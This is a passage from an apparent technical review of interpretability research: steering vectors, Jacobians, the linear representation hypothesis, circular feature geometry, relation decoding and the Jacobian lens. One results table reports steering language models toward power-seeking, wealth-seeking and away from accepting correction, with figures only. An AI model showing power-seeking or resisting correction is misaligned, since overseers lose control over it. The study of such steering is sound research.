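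They also acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made the model robust for some other reason, or later layers may return unusual activations to the region where real ones lie. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone does not show that a direction is a feature.

### How small pushes grow or shrink across layers

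The Jacobian of each layer shows what the layer does to a very small push. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated these Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. They then multiplied them together to follow a push from the first layer to the last.

They summarize the result by its effective rank, which is k if k directions carry all the sensitivity equally. In Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for the whole stack. Training seems to produce most of this narrowing. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to 42 after.

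The effect of a small push therefore depends heavily on its direction. If the model were equally sensitive to exactly seven directions and insensitive to the rest, a random push would have about 4% of the effect of an equally long push along one of the seven (√(7/4,096) ≈ 0.04). A low effective rank means only that the other directions have relatively small effects, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe them as not surviving.

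The eigenvalues of a Jacobian are a poor guide to how a push grows over several layers. An eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size means that the corresponding pattern shrinks each time the same layer acts on it. But a layer that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5 and still turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. A second such layer gives (10, 0.25), which is about the same length, and further layers shrink it. Matrices that can temporarily amplify a push in this way are non-normal.

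Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normality from each layer's Jacobian without changing the eigenvalues. The effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so the narrowing depends heavily on non-normality.

In these calculations, each layer processed a single token in isolation, so its attention weight was always 1 and a push could not redirect attention to another token, as it can in the full model. The test of non-normality also used Jacobians averaged over the samples, and a product of averages can differ from the average of the products. A Jacobian describes the response only to very small pushes, so it cannot show where a plateau ends.

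### The steering Hessian

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to explain why steering backfires. They choose a target token that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss as the negative logarithm of its probability. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss curves most along its sharp directions and least along its flat ones.

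The researchers tested four behaviors at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 36 combinations. The condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727. These values depend on how long the estimation runs. In one combination, the condition number rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80, as the algorithm found flatter directions.

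A high condition number does not show that the later layers are strongly curved. Azizi and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts:

H = λ² E[JᵀCJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²gⱼ]

J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits z, ℓ is the loss, C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, gⱼ is the function that computes logit j, and E is the average over prompts. If the later layers are linear, the second part is zero, but the first part, called the Gauss-Newton term, is generally not, because the loss itself is a curved function of the logits.

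Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the target's lead is 2t, where t is the size of the push. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−2t)), whose second derivative is 1 at t = 0 even though the lead is linear in t. Along a direction where the lead is 0.1t, the second derivative is 0.0025, or 400 times smaller. This curvature grows with the square of the lead's slope, so the loss can have very sharp and very flat directions even when the network is linear.

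Azizi and colleagues say that the Gauss-Newton term typically dominates the Hessian. The condition numbers are therefore evidence that some directions affect the logits far more than others. They are weaker evidence that extending a local linear explanation fails along the sharp directions. The researchers attribute anti-steering to Jacobians that vary erratically between inputs, but the Hessian is an average over 12 prompts and does not measure that variation.

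They also steered with only the part of the usual vector that lies in the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled to the vector's original length. They report that this reversed the intended behavior in all 36 conditions, with anti-steer rates of 53% to 100%. However, they count a prompt as anti-steered whenever the target token is less probable than its opposite, even if it was already less probable without steering. Random directions scored 60% to 86% in most conditions, so many of the rates for sharp directions are no higher than random directions would give. The rates near 100%, such as those for refusal in Llama, are harder to explain this way.

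Removing these directions gives better evidence that they are harmful. They make up only about 1% to 5% of the usual vector's squared length, so removing them barely changes the vector's direction. Yet the shortened vector did better in all 25 comparisons of generated text. For one layer of Mistral-7B, the average sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the comparisons tested each behavior at only one strength, either 3 or 5. The usual vector may already have been too strong at that setting, so using less of it could have produced some of the same improvement.

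## Measurements of whether concepts are straight directions

A response curve shows how far one direction extends from one starting point. Using the same steering vector on every prompt also assumes that the direction means the same thing at every activation. The linear representation hypothesis would justify this assumption, but researchers use the name for several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

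### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. It distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the feature in the counterexample is not one of the linear ones. Most papers that mention the hypothesis rely on the weak form, although it gives little support to a study of any particular feature.

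Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, since changing any of these can change the result. One of their examples is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. In two language models, linear maps captured relations between things that often appear together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not between rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. The main proofs that training favors linear structure apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

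### Reading, storing and changing a feature

A network stores features linearly if its activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the amount of one feature. A feature is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the activation's entries, called a linear probe, gives the amount of that feature. It is linearly changeable if adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the model's behavior as though the amount had changed. These three properties are easy to confuse because each involves a vector with as many entries as the activation.

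*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the difference between storing and reading with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with 2 units of "cat" and 1 of "happy" has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" correctly, since 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and "happy" does not affect the reading because the probe is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). But the probe is a poor steering vector. Adding it to the activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94, while adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged.

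The two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first entry of every activation, the storage vector for "cat" becomes (2, 0), but the probe has to become (0.5, −0.75) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between them falls from 0.8 to 0.55, although the features haven't changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as no real change. If only rotations and shifts count, lengths and angles are facts about the representation. If any invertible linear map counts, lengths and angles depend on the choice of coordinates, but the number of dimensions a feature occupies does not.

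The cosine similarity between two queries in an attention head is not determined by what the model computes. The head compares queries and keys by their dot product, so in a basic transformer we can multiply one entry of every query by 10 and divide the same entry of every key by 10 without changing any output. This turns the queries (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (10, 0) and (10, 1), and raises their cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0.995. The rescaling leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it does not affect the cosine similarities that researchers report for steering vectors there.

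Yao and colleagues also point out that a single study can switch between versions of the hypothesis. Arditi and colleagues studied how models refuse requests. They added a refusal vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and separately removed the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept each as valid but object to treating them as evidence for the same mathematical object.

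### How many features fit

Storing features linearly takes far fewer dimensions if they don't also have to be read out linearly. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active in any one text. Earlier results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the readout can be nonlinear. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough.

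For a million features with ten active at a time, and ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 115 dimensions for a nonlinear readout and between 500 and 1,400 for a linear one. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the nonlinear figure, but nearly triples the lower linear figure and quadruples the upper one. The linear figures grow faster because of interference, meaning that a linear probe also picks up a little of every other active feature. With k features active, each overlap must therefore be smaller than about 1/k of the allowed error, and the number of dimensions needed to keep many directions that close to right angles grows with k². Passing the probe's result through an activation function does not help much.

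Both requirements leave room for exponentially many features, so the result supports the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. It also means that a failed probe does not show that a feature is absent or stored nonlinearly. But the bounds cover every combination of k features, and a trained network might use fewer dimensions by letting features that rarely occur together overlap.

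### Whether the residual stream makes directions reliable

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt rejects some researchers' argument that directions should work because every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream. The stream at a late layer is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions, but adding a vector at one layer also changes every later contribution. Suppose the stream holds the number 1 and the next layer adds its square, which gives 2. If we first add 1 to the stream, the result is 2 + 4 = 6, not 3. Hewitt adds that if being a sum of layer outputs made a network "linear", every network would be linear. Even without residual connections, the current activation is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

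This comparison is less convincing for interventions. In a transformer, the last layer receives v itself plus whatever the later layers add in response to it, while in a network without residual connections it receives only the response. But the response can be large, and Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often partly reverse what the previous layer added.

A better reply is based on training. Garg and colleagues quote an argument from Elhage and colleagues that a neuron can pick out a linearly readable feature in one step, but not a feature in another form, because it starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Training may therefore favor features that later layers can read this way. Hewitt similarly suggests that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions for which additive changes work well. He asks only that researchers justify steering and similar methods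 by their results and not by the architecture. That seems right, because the argument from training gives a reason to expect many straight directions but cannot show that any particular concept has one. Golden's exact matrices do not resolve Hewitt's objection either, since each applies to a single input.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known counterexample to the strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder directions by similarity and scored each group on both criteria. The days of the week ranked 9th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and the activations for the seven days lay on a circle in calendar order.

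If Monday is at (1, 0), each later day is another 51.4° around the circle, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). The tangent at Monday points along (0, 1), so moving along it by the length of one day's arc adds (0, 0.90). The table shows how much adding (0, 0.90) changes each day's angle.

| Starting day | Movement, in days |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0.8 forward |
| Tuesday | 0.4 forward |
| Wednesday | 0.1 back |
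| Thursday | 0.6 back |
| Friday | 1.0 back |
| Saturday | 1.1 back |
| Sunday | 1.2 forward |

Adding a vector that moves Monday most of the way to Tuesday turns Friday into Thursday, because Friday is roughly opposite Monday on the circle and the direction to the next day is roughly reversed there. The seven steps from each day to the next form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and a steering vector for "the next day" built from their average would also be zero. A single matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4° moves every day exactly to the next one, so the operation is linear over the whole circle even though it is not the addition of a vector.

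The days are also easy to read linearly. A probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the rest. With one such probe for each day, the highest reading always identifies the day. The circle would meet the definition of linear readability that Lee and colleagues propose. Engels and colleagues also accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and reject only the claim that one dimension is enough.

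To test whether the circle affects behavior, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer.

A model need not use the same circle to do the calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They showed this by patching activations between addition prompts and calendar questions. When they patched an activation from "6+8=" into a calendar question, the model answered February. When they patched activations from calendar questions into addition prompts, it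 output the ordinary sum (or that sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time, but never a month. The addition happens at layer 18, while the circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25.

The numbers themselves lie on several circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at the same point as 4, but they are at different points on the circle with period 20. Here too, "add one" is not a fixed vector, because on the circle with period 2 the step from an even number to an odd one is the opposite of the step from odd to even. Feucht and colleagues used these circles to steer calendar answers toward a chosen sum, but this worked only after they enlarged the circles' radius tenfold, so later layers may use more than the circles.

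Lee and colleagues cite a non-circular counterexample from Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied GRUs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. GRUs can represent an item's position by the size of a vector rather than its direction, which gives concentric layers like those of an onion. Transformers seem less likely to rely on such a code in the residual stream, because their normalization steps remove most of the information about size.

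### A straight reading of a curved representation

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the representation is curved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

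A linear probe can recover a value exactly even when moving the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change that value correctly. Suppose the model stores a count t as (cos t, sin t, t), which traces a spiral. The third number gives t exactly, but raising it alone from 0 to π moves the activation from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, π), when the correct point is (−1, 0, π). The probe then outputs π, but any later component that uses the first two numbers still receives their values for t = 0.

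Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Replacing it only within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

The paper gives two reasons for the curve. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a very wide range of sizes, whereas a curve can keep neighboring counts apart at similar sizes. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would have no natural threshold at the end of a line. With several dimensions, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it then responds most strongly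 just before the line is full.

The geometry is much straighter near the end of the model. There, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. So a claim that the model represents length linearly would be more accurate for late layers than for early ones.

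### Between the days

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between concepts in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. On our circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22% of the radius from the center, far from any day. In the experiment, the model's answer tended to jump between days along straight paths, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Along curved paths fitted through the average activations, probability shifted from one day to the next in order.

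The researchers also measured how far the outputs along each path strayed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the deviation score was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Results were similar for months, letters and ages, with an average improvement of 2.8 times. Both kinds of path end at the same point, so curved paths are better only for the states in between.

The states between two days probably don't represent anything in the model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the same kind of curve at layer 2 instead. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which resembles a series of activation plateaus. At layer 28 the output changed smoothly, but few layers remain after it to turn a gradual change into a step.

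Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's activation toward the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations toward the center of the circle but not around it.

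Their last test helps show whether a direction keeps its meaning in a new context. They took 32,799 web page excerpts that each ended in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and changed their arrangement little. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore fairly consistent across contexts, although the vector from one day to the next is different for each day.

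Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the days' names, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Age and color may not show the same pattern.

### When a curved path steers better

In most steering problems, no one knows the shape in advance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by mapping activations into a space of polynomial combinations of their entries. The method moves in a straight line in that space and converts the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space.

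The first test of the method used artificial data from spheres whose radius was 10 divided by a curvature setting. Below a setting of 2, straight and curved steering performed about equally well. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, while curved steering stayed stable. Simple geometry is consistent with this. A step of length 1 along the tangent ends outside the sphere by 2% of the radius when the radius is 5 (a setting of 2), and by 28% when it is 1.25 (a setting of 8). The thresholds depend on the size of the steps, so they are not general limits for language models.

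The results on two small language models were mixed. The first four rows below give the rise in the probability of the answer that matches the behavior, in percentage points. The other rows give the rise in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned.

| Behavior or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
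| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. It did better in seven of the eight on multiple-choice behaviors, but in only three of the eight on traits in free text. In Phi, straight steering had large effects on the traits but barely affected the behaviors, so some of the gap on Phi's behaviors may come from a poor choice of strength or layer for the multiple-choice questions.

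Raval and colleagues attribute their gains to curvature, but their main measurement of curvature in language models is hard to interpret. They divide the distance along a learned surface, in units of activation, by the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder. If the decoder just multiplied those coordinates by 5, the surface would be flat and the ratio would still be 5. So a ratio far from 1 doesn't by itself show that the activations are curved.

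Image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask for the intermediate stages of a concept. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted the FLUX.1 model for five stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, starting from the same random noise each time. They gave each intermediate stage a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means it lies on the line between the first and last stages and 1 means its displacement from the first stage is at right angles to that line. The scores were all above 0.4 and typically above 0.7.

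Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve through all five stages and assigns each activation a position along it. The push then depends on where the activation already is, and it becomes an ordinary steering vector if the curve is straight. On a measure of how far the images depart from those produced by direct prompts (lower is better), the curve scored 28.6 and the straight direction 47.9. As the steering strength increased, the straight direction tended to leave hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while the curve produced wavy hair in between. The curve also did better over the full range when the researchers fitted both methods to only the first three stages.

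On new images, the curve still left 47% of the variation in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight direction. The bend matters less over short distances. For hair, a straight line misses about 25% of the variation in the fitted curve over the full range from straight to coily, and steadily less over shorter stretches.

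## Averaging local linear maps over many inputs

A matrix, such as the rotation that moves every weekday to the next, can change each activation differently, whereas a steering vector changes them all in the same way. Researchers can build such a matrix by averaging the Jacobians from many inputs. The average describes the model globally only if it also works on inputs left out of it.

### One map for each relation

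Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built one map for each relation, such as the relation between a country and its capital. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the map's input is the activation s at the end of the name in a middle layer. Its output is the final-layer activation F(s) from which the model predicts "trumpet". They calculated F(sᵢ) and the Jacobian Jᵢ for eight subjects and averaged the results:

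W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

For a new subject, the map predicts Ws + b. Suppose each activation were a single number, and one subject has s = 1, F = 3 and a slope of 2, while another has s = 3, F = 8 and a slope of 3. W is the average slope, 2.5. The constants are 3 − 2×1 = 1 and 8 − 3×3 = −1, so their average, b, is 0. For a new subject with s = 2, the map predicts 2.5×2 + 0 = 5.

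The map's predictions changed too little from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. With this scaling, the share of subjects for which the map's top word matched the model's rose from 43% to 59%, averaged over relations.

They also measured the shortfall directly in four relations. Between two subjects, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as the unscaled W predicted. They measured this change along the direction the output moved, so the ratio also rises when W predicts the wrong direction. Activation plateaus would produce such a shortfall, because the slope would be low at each real subject and high in between, but the study did not test for plateaus.

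The study covered 47 relations and counted only facts that GPT-J got right. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. For capitals, it matched the model 84% to 87% of the time across four wordings of the prompt. For company CEOs, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. An average Jacobian exists for every relation, even when it describes the model poorly, so we have to test each one.

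Fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples worked less well than averaging their Jacobians. This is expected, because a Jacobian measures the slope in all 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's activations, while each example gives a regression only one point.

To test whether the model uses the directions in W, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If o is the output for Miles Davis and o′ is the output for the guitarist Cat Stevens, the change

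Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They used an approximate inverse that keeps only W's strongest directions, because an exact inverse would amplify noise in the weak ones. On average, 81% of such edits gave the intended answer. For the relations they examined layer by layer, this was about as effective as replacing one subject's activation with the other's.

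The edits are good evidence that W has the right directions, but not that it has the right size. The formula leaves out β, so each edit in GPT-J was 2.25 times as long as it would be with the rescaled map. The researchers also chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible.

A relation's map can work in contexts unlike those that produced it. In one test, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the same sentence a third time. In 11,891 tests of this kind, covering many relations, the model's top word was the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

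The choice of layer matters more. The map from athletes to their sports worked at layers 7 through 17 and failed abruptly after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next word. When the sport was itself the next word after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in later layers.

### What the matrix and the constant contribute

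Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, used Ws without the constant. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, Ws matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full map. On other relations, Ws matched 40% of the time and the full map 61%.

Xia and Kalita found a similar contrast in Llama-7B across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. For plurals, W alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colors of things, W alone scored 19% and the full map 70%. The constant may help more with colors because many things share a few colors, while a plural depends closely on the word itself. They did not test whether editing activations with these maps changes the model's answers.

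Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show why the size of W matters by writing the prediction as

mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term, which they call the anchor, is the average output and is the same for every subject. Suppose it favors "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 logits, and for Italy the second term favors "Rome" by 2 before it is multiplied by β. The map then outputs "Paris" when β = 1, but "Rome" when β = 3, because the second term now favors "Rome" by 6. If W is too small, the map therefore tends to give the same answer for every subject.

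They also combined the matrix from one map with the constant from another, using OLMo-3-7B and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The original map for capitals gave 12 correct capitals, while its constant alone gave none. Combining that constant with the matrix from the map for largest cities still gave 12 correct capitals. Combining the matrix for capitals with the constant for largest cities gave 8 correct largest cities, compared with 12 for the original map. Much of the difference between the two relations is therefore in the constants, and the matrices, which are averaged Jacobians, are partly interchangeable.

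If so, it should be possible to predict which relations have good linear maps without using the relation itself. Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight subjects of the same type, using prompts such as "Spain is known for". They applied this "entity lens" to other subjects and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, the typical rank correlated at 0.74 with how often the relation's own map matched the model.

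They conclude that a relation is easier to decode linearly if its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. The result supports this, but the correlation was only 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, a simpler readout without a Jacobian predicted the maps' success better (a correlation of 0.79 against 0.66).

Judging a map by how often it matches the model's top word can also overstate how good the map is. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always returns "University" would match all 54 without containing any information about where each person studied.

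### One map for every context

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a single matrix per layer for all relations and contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it as

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average E runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is

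lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction, called a J-lens vector, and its score depends on the dot product of that vector with the activation. Unlike the relation maps, the lens has no constant, so it does not try to reproduce the model's output. It ranks the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

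One prompt given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the Anthropic researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation, leaving everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

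On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer, "8", but that is unlikely to fully explain why the swap worked, because swapping the intermediates took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did.

If a J-lens vector has the same meaning in every context, swapping it for another should work whatever the question. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred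 where the original activation contained little of the vector being replaced.

They also compared J-lens vectors with directions they had found by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder, and repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

| Part swapped | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
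| J-lens part of the averaged directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value in later layers | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the averaged directions' variance but most of their effect. The last row suggests that the rest had its effect mainly by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Translation and sonnet writing also became much worse, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on math problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps.

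These experiments also show where the lens does not apply. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the famous author it chose, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In a task with fixed-width text, changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the model's answer about a line's length from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the line. The lens can therefore find a representation of line length that the model uses to answer questions, even though it uses a different one to format text.

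Some of the failures may occur because the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection" therefore appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear at all. The readout also does not show how concepts are related. The researchers warn that some readouts make no sense to a human reader, but they did not measure how often this happens.

### Which directions survive averaging

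An average can differ greatly from every matrix that goes into it. Suppose the local map rotates activations by 60° in one context and by −60° in another. Both matrices leave lengths unchanged, but their average halves every length and doesn't rotate anything.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found a large gap between average and individual Jacobians in four open models when they compared the sizes of their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. They then worked out which directions remain strong in the average. For a small push along a direction v, the length of the average response is the product of three factors:

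‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the response. ρ_τ measures how much the responses agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how much they agree across contexts. Both are 1 when the responses agree perfectly and 0 when they cancel completely.

In the table, each response is a single number, and a push affects the next two tokens in each of two contexts.

| Direction | Responses in context 1 | Responses in context 2 | Size a | Agreement over positions | Agreement over contexts | Average response |
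|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6, −4 | 6, −4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6, 6 | −4, −4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Direction A has the smallest responses but the strongest average. A could represent the topic of a document, while B could represent something that changes from word to word, such as the part of speech. C resembles the café example, in which rain brought customers to one branch and kept them away from the other.

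The formula is exact for any set of Jacobians, so it always holds on the text used to build the lens. Whether the surviving directions stay strong and consistent on new text has to be tested. Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens's leading directions beat random directions on all three factors in each of the four models. The directions along which activations vary most also produced large responses. In Qwen3-14B, these responses were as large as those from the lens's directions after the first five.

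The J-lens vectors for words are mixtures of these surviving directions. Each direction's share depends on its strength in the average and on how well the response to it matches the word's row in the unembedding matrix. A concept that the model uses constantly can therefore be missing from the readout because its effects vary between contexts.

Small combinations of J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's presence in the average Jacobian does not indicate how much of the variance it accounts for. For example, if activations varied 100 times as much along one axis as along another, but later layers responded only to the second, the average Jacobian would keep only the second axis, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. The low figure is consistent with the theory, but 90% would be equally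 consistent, so the figure does not confirm it.

A useful lens needs relatively little data. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens averaged over ten passages was better at finding intermediate concepts than the alternatives the researchers tested, and using 1,000 passages improved it only modestly. We would expect this if responses that differ between contexts cancel. If they were independent, averaging over ten passages would reduce them to about a third of their original size, and averaging over 1,000 to about 3%.

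However, some positions influence the average much more than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. For example, if one pair has a response of 100 and 99 others each have a response of 0.1, the average is 1.1, and the one large response contributes 91% of it. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involved a few positions that affected many later tokens or were affected by many earlier ones.

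Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at finding intermediate concepts. The lens may therefore describe a few influential positions better than typical ones. In the original experiments, taking the median across passages instead of the mean made little difference, but using the median did not remove the imbalance between positions within each passage.

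### Average slopes and regression slopes

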